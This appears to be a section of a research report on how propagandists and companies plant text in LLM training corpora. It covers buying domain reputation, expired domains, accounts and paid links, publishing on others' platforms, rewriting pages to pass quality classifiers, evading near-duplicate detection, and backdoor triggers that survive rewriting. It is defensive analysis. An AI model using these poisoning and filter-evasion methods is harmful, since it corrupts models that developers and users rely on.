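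These counts don't measure the effect on a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, looked for Chinese state media in a corpus, in what models had memorized and in their answers. In CulturaX, a filtered multilingual corpus, 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from this material, commercial models completed it 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text.

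Waight and colleagues tested the effect on answers by continuing to train Llama 2, an older open model, on the state-coordinated text. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Such text can therefore change a model's answers, at least when the model is trained on a concentrated set of it after pretraining.

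It's harder to show that state media has already changed the answers of commercial models. When the researchers asked these models about China's leaders and institutions in both languages, human raters found the Chinese answer more favorable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. State media in the training data would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between what people write in Chinese and in English.

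## What does it cost to buy or earn a good reputation for a website?

A seeder who owns a website can publish anything on it, but Common Crawl may save few pages from a site that nobody links to, and search engines may rank the site too low for a chatbot to find. A good reputation helps with both problems, and a seeder can buy much of it. Borrowed reputation is standing that a seeder buys or inherits from an established domain, account or platform.

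### Why a signal has to be expensive to fake

A defender can use four signals to judge a site without reading much of it. Age is the time since someone registered the site's domain, the name in its web address. History is what the site used to publish, much of which survives in public archives. Incoming links suggest that other site owners found the site worth linking to, and traffic suggests that people visit it.

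Honest owners gain all four signals by running a site that people like, so the signals cost them almost nothing extra, but a seeder has to pay for them. A signal helps the defender only while faking it costs more than the seeder gains. If anyone can buy a link for $5, for example, links may be poor evidence that people like a site.

Suppose a reputation costs *R* and raises the inclusion probability from *p* to *p*′. A seeder who wants *n* documents in the corpus, at *c* per attempt, should buy it if

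*R* < *cn*(1/*p* − 1/*p*′).

The rough estimate of *p* for an article on a seeder's own site was 0.9%. At the hypothetical ten cents per article, getting 250 documents into the corpus would cost about $2,800. A reputation that doubled *p* would halve that cost, so it would be worth buying for less than $1,400.

### Who pays attention to reputation

Developers mostly ignore reputation signals when they filter training data. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) reviewed published filters and found that nearly all of them use only a page's text. The exceptions are blocklists and a few corpora that start from links shared on social media.

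Common Crawl does use links. It decides which sites to crawl, and how deeply, mainly by harmonic centrality:

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*, *v*).

Here *d*(*u*, *v*) is the number of links a reader must follow to get from site *u* to site *v*, and the sum covers every other site. Suppose the web has 14 million sites and readers can reach a famous one from nearly all of them in three clicks. Its score is about 4.7 million. If the famous site links to a new one, readers can reach the new site in four clicks, so the new site scores about 3.5 million. But if 100 new sites all link to each other and have no other links, each scores only 99. One link from a well-connected site therefore raises a new site's score far more than links from a ring of unknown sites.

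However, links are a poor guide to quality. Ostendorff simulated crawls that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Starting with the sites most central in the link network collected 0.7–1.8 times as many high-quality pages as choosing sites at random, depending on the quality classifier. Choosing sites with perfect knowledge of their quality would have collected 4–8 times as many.

Reading a few pages from each site worked much better. About half of the variation in quality scores was between sites, so Ostendorff tested a crawler that samples three pages per site and then fully crawls the best sites. It collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling every site to the same depth. If Common Crawl adopted this method, a seeder would need fewer links but would have to fill most of the site with good text.

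A developer who accepted only well-connected sites would also lose useful material. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained models on different mixtures of central and obscure sites. Training on an even mixture gave an average score of 41.4% on 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for a random sample. Text from obscure sites helped with factual knowledge and common sense, while text from central sites helped with symbolic reasoning. PageRank, a link-based score that Google's founders devised, didn't help.

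For now, someone planting text gains more from a site's reputation in search than in the filters that select training data. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain, so whoever controls a respected domain has an advantage when publishing new pages. Google's spam rules now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search results.

### Waiting for a new domain to age

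Registering a domain is cheap. In *Panning for gold.com*, Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues (2018) found that the lowest price at one bulk buyer's preferred registrar was $10.47. At that price, holding a domain for two years costs about $21.

The main obstacle to getting a good reputation is the time it takes. A rule that excluded sites less than two years old would stop a seeder from setting up a new site to influence next month's election. It would do little against an organization that plans ahead and keeps a stock of domains. It would also shut out every honest new site for two years.

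Seeders who register domains in bulk often leave a pattern. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* describes 128 domains with nearly identical registration details and content, all linking to one another. Registering them separately and giving each its own design would hide the pattern but take more work. A domain that sits empty for two years gains age but no history, links or visitors.

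### Buying an expired domain

Owners rent domains and lose them if they stop paying. About 80 days later, anyone can register the name and take over whatever links still point to it. Miramirkhani and colleagues followed 28 million expiring domains for nine months in 2017. Buyers registered only about 10% of them, mostly on the day they became available.

The domains that buyers took immediately averaged 49 months old, compared with 32 months for the rest. They were also more likely to have pages in the Internet Archive (10.8%, compared with 3.2%). Speculators compete for attractive names at auction, so $10.47 is the minimum price. But in a sample of about 874,000 domains that nobody had taken after two months, 2,834 were more than 15 years old. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* therefore argues that some domains retain valuable trust even though speculators don't want them. A seeder could get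 such a domain without bidding against anyone.

Buyers hardly have to wait, because at least 75,000 domains became available each day. Registering a deleted domain preserves its old links and archived pages but resets its recorded age. A writer at the trade publication Domain Name Wire recalls earning over $1,000 a day in advertising from expired domains until Google began discounting links that predated a domain's deletion. Companies that sell expired domains later began arranging direct transfers instead of letting the domains be deleted first.

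Defenders can check whether a site has changed owner or subject. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that flags likely ownership changes using only records of domain lookups. Many ownership changes are innocent, so a flag is only a reason to look closer. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google announced a rule against buying expired domains mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little value. One of the rule's current examples is casino content on a former elementary school's site. A seeder who keeps the old subject is harder to spot, but must find an expired site whose subject suits the message.

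Security blacklists are less helpful because a slanted article about kettles contains no malware. In one part of the study by Miramirkhani and colleagues, 94% of the re-registered domains that turned malicious served malware.

### Lapsed domains in published datasets

Buying expired domains was once an unusually cheap way to insert images into training datasets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets such as LAION-400M, whose publishers release image addresses and captions but not the images. Developers download the images later, sometimes years later, when some of the domains have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls what developers download from it.

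An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year, or about 41,000 images at a seventh of a cent each, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because its creators had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases. They also bought a few of the lapsed domains and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

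Six datasets then added a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops this attack but also discards a lot of good data. When the researchers revisited a dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing.

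Common Crawl stores the text of each page, so buying a domain can't alter what is already in the archive. But the new owner controls what the next crawl finds. Hashes don't solve this problem, because web pages change so often that a difference from the old version is little evidence of tampering. Carlini and colleagues conclude that any notion of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best."

### Buying accounts

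A seeder can also borrow an established platform's reputation by using accounts there. Most platforms require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index that tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average verification prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The global average was about $0.10 for X and Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

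Those prices understate the cost of a working account because some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. At 26 cents per attempt, a working account costs about $1.24 with the first and at most 29 cents with the second. Platforms can often recognize and block the cheap virtual phone numbers that some sellers use, but physical SIM cards are harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's.

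An account with a history costs more than a new one because someone has already spent time aging it, so the buyer can use it almost immediately. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists a shop offering high-trust Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. These are asking prices, and they don't show whether the accounts work or what an aged forum account costs. To find resold accounts, a platform can look for sudden changes in an old account's location, subject or habits. Sellers also use fake profiles to create links.

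### Paying for links

People have long sold links openly. *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace* (2015) counted 39,520 services on one site, including links, followers and website traffic, at prices from $1 to $999. Among the leading sellers, a $29 package of links earned the most, with 1,364 sales.

Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019), in *Purchased Fame*, bought 12 packages of links for $6–86 each to test their effects. One $6 package contained 74 links from fake profiles and social media, about eight cents per link. Most packages used private blog networks, which are groups of websites that exist to link to paying customers. Links from these networks mostly cost $5–8 each. Sellers delivered within two days to two weeks.

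On Google, even the expensive link packages produced no apparent improvement, and two of the sites that received them fell in the results. On Bing, four of the 12 sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a search. The researchers tested each package on only one site, so they couldn't draw firm conclusions about how well paid links work in general.

In *Tranco* (2018), researchers bought links to raise a site's position in Majestic, which ranks sites by their incoming links. The site held its position for more than two months after they stopped paying, because Majestic kept counting links that had disappeared.

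Google prohibits buying or selling links to influence rankings unless the site marks them as paid. A seeder who breaks the rule risks losing all the purchased reputation at once. In 2013, Google uncovered a link-selling network called Anglo Rank and penalized the network's sites and those of its customers.

Link sellers have trouble hiding because they must link to their customers. Van Goethem and colleagues started with the networks that had sold them links, followed the networks' other links to likely customers, and looked for more sites linking to those customers. Their classifier flagged 3,552 of the 52,777 candidates as network sites. In tests on labeled sites, it found 98.4% of network sites, and 98.5% of the sites it flagged were network sites.

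The 12 packages cost $427, or about 12 cents for each network site found. That excludes staff time, the labeling of 1,277 sites by hand and a month of crawling on 15 virtual machines, though a search engine could spread that expense over every search it serves. But the method finds only networks that share customers with ones already known. It also relies partly on network sites looking alike, and language models have since made it cheaper to vary their text.

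### Earning links

The remaining option is to publish something useful enough that other people link to it without payment. The maker of the Brindle kettle could run a guide to limescale, water quality and kettle repair. The main cost is writers' wages, and it can take years to work. Site rankings also change slowly. Ostendorff found that sites' link-based rankings up to about 15 months apart had a correlation of at least 0.85, where 1 would mean the order hadn't changed.

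There is nothing fake about these links for a defender to detect. To find the slant, someone has to examine the articles.

The comparison below shows what a seeder might spend over two years. It uses the 2017 domain fee of $10.47, and the other prices are hypothetical. Each group of 100 domains carries 5,000 articles at ten cents apiece. The useful site publishes two articles a week at $100 each, and a tenth of them favor the Brindle.

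| | 100 new domains | 100 expired domains | One useful site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | $2,094 | $2,094, or $11,047 if each costs $100 at auction | $21 |
| Writing | $500 | $500 | $20,800 |
| Total | $2,594 | $2,594–11,547 | $20,821 |
| Delay before use | Two years | Days or weeks | Up to two years |
| Likely giveaway | Shared registration details and design | Change of owner or subject | The slant itself |
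| Slanted articles published | 5,000 | 5,000 | 21 |
| Slanted articles in the corpus | 45 | 150 | 21 |
| Cost of each | $58 | $17–77 | $991 |

The number that reach the corpus depends on *p*. I assume *p* is 0.9% for new domains, which may be generous for sites without links. For expired domains I assume 3%, because I guess that inherited links lead Common Crawl to save more of their pages. For the useful site, I assume every article gets in.

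Expired domains are the cheapest option unless the auction price is high, and they save almost two years. But a defender who recognizes that the 100 sites are connected can remove them all at once. If that happened half the time, the average cost per article would double to $35–154.

The useful site costs $991 per slanted article before counting its income. If it earns $20,000 from advertising and kettle sales, the net cost falls to about $39 per slanted article. A government contractor trying to spread a false story can't count on that income, so a defense that forces seeders to earn their links is much harder on propagandists than on companies with something to sell.

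### When most of the site is useful

If the company chooses the useful site, the developer gets 187 good articles about kettles and 21 that favor the Brindle, instead of 5,000 pages of cheap promotion. The model learns more about limescale from articles the company paid for. Judged by the quality of the whole corpus, this is a success for the defender.

It may not be a success on the subject the company cares about. If 40 other pages compare the Brindle with its rival, the 21 slanted articles would make up 34% of the text on that subject. A developer who repeats high-scoring pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, might include each slanted article seven times and the other pages once, which would raise the slanted share to 79%. The good articles make this worse if their reputation helps the slanted ones get into the training data.

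The company could also publish honestly for two years and then use the site's good record to spread false content, or sell the site to someone who will. A three-page sample would probably miss the change, and so would any check based on the site's age or links. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check either the correctness of the content or the provenance of its source. A site with an earned reputation would pass a provenance check, so only a check of the content would help in this case.

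I would therefore count the useful site as a success only if the slanted articles are true, or if the subject has enough other coverage to outweigh them. A page of honest reasons to buy a Brindle meets that standard, but a false founding date that few other pages could correct does not, even if the site's advice on limescale is good. If the hidden pages carry a backdoor, the useful pages don't make up for it, because the trigger is too rare for other text to counteract.

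## What do seeders gain by publishing on platforms they do not own?

A seeder who has no reputable website can publish on someone else's and benefit from a reputation that other people built. News sites sell space for sponsored articles, and press-release wires distribute announcements to other sites for a fee. Forums, blogging platforms and code repositories let almost anyone post for free.

Common Crawl and Google both favor pages on established sites, and a comment can pass a training-data filter because of the article above it. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) points out that developers also often give Wikipedia extra weight as a source.

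A respected host is also hard to block without losing other useful text. Suppose a newspaper's site has 100,000 articles and the maker of the Brindle kettle paid for 100 of them. A developer who blocks the site to keep out those 100 also loses the other 99,900. If the company had put the same articles on its own site, the developer could block that site without losing anything else.

Sponsored articles are probably a bad buy for training data alone, though. At the hypothetical ten cents per article and a roughly 0.9% chance of inclusion for articles on a seeder's own site, each document in the corpus costs about $11. Even if a sponsored article were certain to be included, it would have to cost less than that to be the better buy, and publishers presumably charge far more. Sponsorship makes more sense for a seeder who also wants human readers or a high position in search results, where a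 chatbot may find the article. On free platforms, the seeder pays only for writing and accounts.

### Paid press releases in a model's memory

The Chinese network Glassbridge mostly failed to get its own articles into Common Crawl, but the press releases it carries for paying customers did get in. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base on one of these, a March 2023 release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoting a documentary on the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War. Given the opening, the model reproduced the release almost word for word. It still gave the documentary's correct title when the researchers changed its settings. It also reproduced phone numbers and addresses from announcements by public relations firms linked to the network.

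The release almost certainly reached the model, but perhaps not through Glassbridge. It also appeared on PR Newswire, a large commercial wire, and other sites may have reprinted it. Because models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data, several copies probably survived Meta's filtering. The test doesn't show whether the release changed the model's answers about the Iraq War.

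Reprints lower a press release's cost per copy only if the developer doesn't remove duplicates. If a release costs a hypothetical $500 and 200 sites reprint it, each copy costs $2.50, but if the developer keeps only one copy, the seeder has spent $500 on it.

Other campaigns have used the same channel. The security company Mandiant found that HaiEnergy, a pro-China campaign, spread material through two press-release services, including Times Newswire, and through subdomains (parts of a site with their own address prefix) of legitimate American news outlets. RSIS's *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024) describes suspected fake Singaporean news sites that appear to originate from SeaPRWire, a distributor with a "strategic relationship" with Times Newswire. Some of the sites' content matched a foreign country's political interests, and some only promoted businesses.

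### Google's rule against borrowed rankings

Search engines faced this tactic before AI developers did. People in the search industry call it parasite SEO (search engine optimization). Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday-loan company that pays a respected website to publish its content and links. The page ranks well because the site does.

Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 that let human reviewers demote the offending part of a site and leave the rest alone. Some publishers then argued that they were partners in producing the content. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) rejected that defense in November, stating that the host's involvement or oversight made no difference if the purpose was to exploit the host's ranking.

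Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with sales links are ordinary sources of income. In the European Publishers Council's *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google’s "Site Reputation Abuse"*, four press associations complained that Google penalized sites regardless of content quality. On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation of Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law imposing extra duties on the largest digital platforms. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Google called the investigation misguided and noted that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

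Google has partly conceded. According to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), since 30 August 2026 these demotions have not affected searches made in the EU, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. For those searches, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Demotions continue elsewhere. Reuters reported in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) that a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement. The investigation appears to still be open.

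Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, describes separation as "a withdrawal of a subsidy" and argues that it may eventually have nearly the same effect as a demotion. But Google says that a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, and gives no timetable, so a seeder who needs attention for only a few weeks might lose little. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) warns that the change could let more low-quality content profit from respected sites, but it made that prediction within a week of the announcement and gives no measurements.

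Even at its strictest, Google's policy did not apply to most of the hosts a seeder might use. It exempts press-release wires, forums, comment sections, opinion pieces, and sponsored articles that a publication promotes to its own readers. A separate rule covers spam that users post.

### What carries over to training data

Google's reviewers check whether a section's design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for the text, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. An AI developer could automate the quality and duplicate checks. Design is harder to use because extraction software usually discards it before the filters run. Human review, which Google calls rare even in search, could cover only a tiny fraction of the 252.6 billion pages that Olmo 3's developers started with.

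When Google demotes a publisher, the publisher loses visitors, so it has a reason to complain or to drop its sponsored section. It probably never finds out if an AI developer leaves that section out of a training corpus. Developers can therefore give less weight to hosted text with much less resistance than Google met, but doing so puts no pressure on publishers to stop selling the space.

Separating sections doesn't help when the planted text is part of an otherwise independent article, as on Wikipedia. Brazilek and colleagues studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who made 125 edits to 115 pages. The edits were sourced and followed Wikipedia's rules, but deliberately drew attention to animal welfare in articles about subjects such as fast-food chains. The researchers further trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 of the edited passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages,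 then estimated how much each passage had affected the model's predictions. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions all came from the volunteers. For other questions about the same organizations and people, the volunteers' share of the top ten was no higher than expected by chance.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The random passages were about unrelated subjects, so any text about animal welfare might have had as large an effect. The edits also made up half the documents in the experiment, a far larger share than all of Wikipedia has in Olmo 3's data. And the researchers measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot tells its users.

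### Spreading one message across many platforms

A seeder can post all its documents on one platform or divide them among several. Suppose the company that makes the Brindle has 500 pages giving 1911 as its founding date, which is false, and all of them will reach the corpus unless a platform deletes them. It needs 250 of them in the corpus to outweigh the pages that give the correct year. Each platform has a 30% chance of finding the company's account and deleting everything posted from it.

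| | One platform | Ten platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Pages lost in one removal | 500 | 50 |
| Average number of pages left | 350 | 350 |
| Chance that fewer than 250 are left | 30% | 5% |
| Accounts to maintain | 1 | 10 |

Spreading pages across several platforms makes a seeder much less likely to lose all of them, which is valuable when a campaign needs a minimum number of pages to work. It doesn't change the average number of pages lost.

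Publishing on platforms owned by others can also make one source look like ten. A person who finds the same date on ten sites may assume that ten writers checked it, and a chatbot that retrieves those sites could make the same mistake. But if the pages are identical, deduplication may leave only one in the training corpus, so the seeder has to pay for different versions as well as more accounts.

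The 5% figure assumes that each platform discovers accounts independently. If there is also a 27% chance that one clue exposes all ten accounts, the company fails about 30% of the time, no less often than if it had stayed on one platform. Mandiant, for example, identified 72 HaiEnergy websites that all displayed images and videos from a single server. A spreadsheet on a related site listed several of the 72 sites, apparently as a distribution list.

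No single defender is well placed to see the whole pattern. A platform knows when and from where its users log in but not what the same people post elsewhere, and a model developer has text from all the platforms but no login records.

### Who pays for moderation?

Platforms and site owners pay to remove planted text, or volunteers remove it. AI developers benefit from the cleaner text, usually without contributing. Suppose moderating a kettle forum properly costs $1,000 a year and is worth $800 to its owner, who wants to keep the forum pleasant. If it is also worth $50 to each of ten developers, the total benefit is $1,300. The work is worth doing, but the owner would lose $200 by paying for it alone.

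Developers sometimes pay for a platform's text. Jason Koebler reported for 404 Media in 2024 that Google was paying Reddit $60 million, a report cited in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). But volunteers do much of Reddit's moderation, so the money may not reach the people who delete the spam. Koebler has also reported that companies use Reddit to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search. As chatbots rely more on a forum, seeders gain more by posting there and its moderators have more work.

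Hosts of sponsored articles, by contrast, have an incentive to accept seeded text, because the seeder pays them to publish it. A publisher may still turn down advertisers who would embarrass it, but a slanted comparison of two kettles is unlikely to cause embarrassment.

Moderation would take site owners less work if a few software makers built more of it into their products. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a program for running websites, on 85.2% of pages with comments. They recommend requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and flagging repetitive comments. If WordPress turned such protections on by default, thousands of site owners would not each have to set them up. However, some honest readers would stop commenting, which would be a loss for the sites.

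### What a developer can do short of blocking the host

A developer could score each section of a site, or each author, instead of the whole domain. Ostendorff's experimental crawler judged a site from three sample pages. Judging each section of a 20-section newspaper this way would take 60 pages, which is still little work. The bigger drawback is that honest new sections and writers would no longer benefit from the newspaper's record. Author scores are also easy to evade, since a seeder can invent a new name or publish without one.

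Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could separate comments from the article, then either drop them or filter them on their own. A planted comment would then no longer benefit from the article above it. The developer would need software that recognizes comments, though a version that handled only WordPress would cover most of the pages. Dropping all comments would also lose readers' corrections and useful answers. On a forum, it would remove nearly all the text, because users write it. A filter that scores comments separately would keep more of this text, but a typical comment may be too short to judge reliably.

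Another suggestion is to give less weight to pages where visitors can post without an account, an estimated 0.8% of crawled pages. This would push seeders toward sites that require accounts, where an account often costs only cents. It would also penalize good articles on small blogs whose owners never changed the default settings.

Another proposed defense is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. The developer would have to store and match old copies, and would lose some of the most recent good comments because honest discussions also grow between crawls.

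AI developers can easily give sponsored text less weight when publishers label it. Google already tells sites to mark paid links in the page's code, and a developer could read those marks before extracting the text. Doing this would also lose useful information from some sponsored articles, and from press releases that are the original source for a product recall or a company's results. For press releases, developers could avoid much of that loss by keeping one newswire copy of each and dropping the reprints.

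But if developers include less of the text that is labeled as sponsored, publishers and their customers have a reason to stop labeling it. Suppose 400 pages compare the Brindle with its rival, and the company sponsored 100 of them, or 25%. If the developer includes only a quarter of the sponsored pages, their share falls to about 8%. If half of the sponsored pages then lose their labels, the share rises to about 17%, and human readers can no longer tell that the company paid for the unlabeled pages.

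## Can planted text be written to pass quality and duplicate filters?

A good host helps a seeder only if the developer's filters keep the page. Seeders choose their own wording, so they can try to write text that scores well on quality and doesn't look like a copy. How well this works depends on what the filters measure.

### How developers build a quality classifier

A large language model can grade web pages, but running one over billions of them is expensive. Developers instead have it grade a sample, then train a much smaller model to predict its grades.

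Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used this method to select FineWeb-Edu, the most educational part of the FineWeb corpus. Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The team trained a small classifier on 410,000 of them and tested it on the other 50,000. They then used it to score all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and kept everything at 3 or above, which was about 9% of the tokens. On the test pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82%. F1 is high only if a classifier keeps most of the pages it should and few others. *Gaperon* (2025) reports an F1 of 75% for a similar classifier of English and French pages.

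The selection made models better. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57% on a set of science questions, compared with 46% for one trained equally on ordinary FineWeb. But the grading instructions gave points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, and none for accuracy. Llama may have given some obvious falsehoods lower scores anyway. A classifier with 110 million parameters contains far less factual knowledge, so it has to rely more on how a page reads.

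Other developers skip the grading. They collect a reference set of good text and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages, as the Olmo 3 team did. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this type gives a page the score

*s* = *r* / (*r* + *w*),

where *r* is how common such text is in the reference set and *w* is how common it is on the web. Suppose step-by-step explanations make up 20% of the reference set and 2% of the web. They score 0.91. If news reports make up 1% of the reference set and 10% of the web, they score 0.09. An explanation of how to descale a kettle gets the high score whether or not its advice is correct.

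Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity in style or subject. They also find that these classifiers help mainly by removing bad pages, since the pages that remain don't closely resemble the reference set.

Quality classifiers can pass bad text and reject good text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier whose reference set consisted of questions and answers. The classifier gave some nonsensical text a perfect score, and may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely used classifier of the same type discards too many pages about programming.

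The FineWeb-Edu classifier also scores pages about history, culture and politics higher than pages about business and finance, so political propaganda probably passes it more easily than product promotion does.

### Rewriting 100,000 pages in Wikipedia style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how much style alone affects quality scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in Wikipedia's style, keeping the facts and approximate length, then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two Nvidia classifiers.

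| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Documents that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | about 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. In a further test of that classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas. Even with a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten documents passed.

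The score of one document, an enthusiastic review of a cup of tea, rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which would round up to 3 under the procedure that Penedo and colleagues used. A lesson on binary code that already scored 4.17 did not score any higher.

Most documents still failed, which is less surprising because the average Wikipedia article also scores well below the threshold. *It's All Training* (2026) applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to 100 English documents from each of several corpora. Wikipedia averaged 1.64 and FineWeb 1.21. The rewriting therefore closed roughly 70% of the gap in score between an ordinary page and a Wikipedia article.

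A seeder would care more about the relative change. If about 9% of pages pass unchanged and another 6% pass after rewriting, the pass rate rises to 15%. Getting 250 pages past this one filter then takes about 1,700 pages instead of 2,800, or 40% fewer. This estimate treats FineWeb-Edu's share of tokens as a share of pages, and assumes that no page that would have passed unchanged fails after rewriting. Rewriting therefore helps a seeder, who would still need far more than the 250 pages required if every page passed.

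The experiment may understate what a seeder could do, because it kept each page's subject and facts, while a seeder can choose both. But it tested only the classifier, and a page has to pass the other filters too.

Some of the weakness comes from Llama's lenient grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to grade 100 documents by the same criteria, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The sample favored documents whose scores had changed a lot, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. Still, a developer could pay once for a stricter set of grades and use it on the whole corpus.

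A developer who keeps a fixed percentage of the text on each topic has some automatic protection, because if many seeders improve their style, the score needed to get in rises for everyone. The higher threshold also excludes some honest people who write plainly or badly.

### Revising a comment doesn't help much

Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise comments planted on other people's pages to improve their chances of passing the Olmo 3 filters. The comments contained misinformation, defamation or false statements about which company had made a model. Survival did not rise significantly from one round to the next.

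In one published example, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic. The filters score whole pages, so even an absurd comment makes little difference to the result.

This is compatible with the Wikipedia-style result, because a seeder who owns a page, unlike a commenter, can change all of it and so gain from a better style.

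### How near-duplicate detection works

The style of a planted page doesn't matter if the developer removes the page as a copy. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues list every run of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity *J* of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two combined.

Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word kettle review alters five of its 96 runs. The two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, so *J* is 0.90. Rewriting every sentence brings *J* close to zero, even though a reader would learn the same things from both.

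Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A program assigns each run a number that looks random and records the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is *J*. Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 different numberings, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treat two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of that is

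1 − (1 − *J*<sup>8</sup>)<sup>14</sup>.

| Similarity *J* | Chance that MinHash matches the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.33 | 0.2% |

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the same 14 groups of eight, though it compares runs of characters instead of words. Filters like these catch the Pravda network's copied articles easily, but they miss a thorough paraphrase.

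Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve a developer's corpus. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls, they lost up to 90% of the oldest ones. In one old crawl, the text that remained was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online longer and crawlers save them repeatedly. They went back to removing duplicates only within each crawl, so a planted page that stays online can enter the corpus many times.

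A developer can catch paraphrases by comparing what documents mean. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. *DecomposeRL* (2026) added this step for a dataset of factual claims because MinHash had missed paraphrased pairs. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used both MinHash and embeddings on manufacturing text from FineWeb, and together they removed about 80% of the documents.

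*SemHash-LLM* (2026) warns that the amount of computing such methods need, and the choice of a threshold, are hard to control across billions of documents. *FOLD* (2026) treats comparing meaning as a supplement to comparing wording.

The threshold is a problem because honest writers often agree. If 40 customers independently report that the Brindle boils slowly, their reviews have similar meanings, and a strict filter might keep only a few. The same filter would miss the false founding date if it appeared in articles on very different topics, because an article's embedding mostly reflects its main subject.

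### When the developer rewrites the text

Some developers now have language models rewrite web pages before training on them, which also changes any planted text in those pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes this rewriting as a move beyond filtering, meant to keep a page's information while presenting it better.

Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in documents that had passed the filters, then had a small commercial model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia.

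| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger with a harmful answer | 6.7% (trigger), 70.0% (harmful content) |
| Trigger with a garbled answer | 1.2% |
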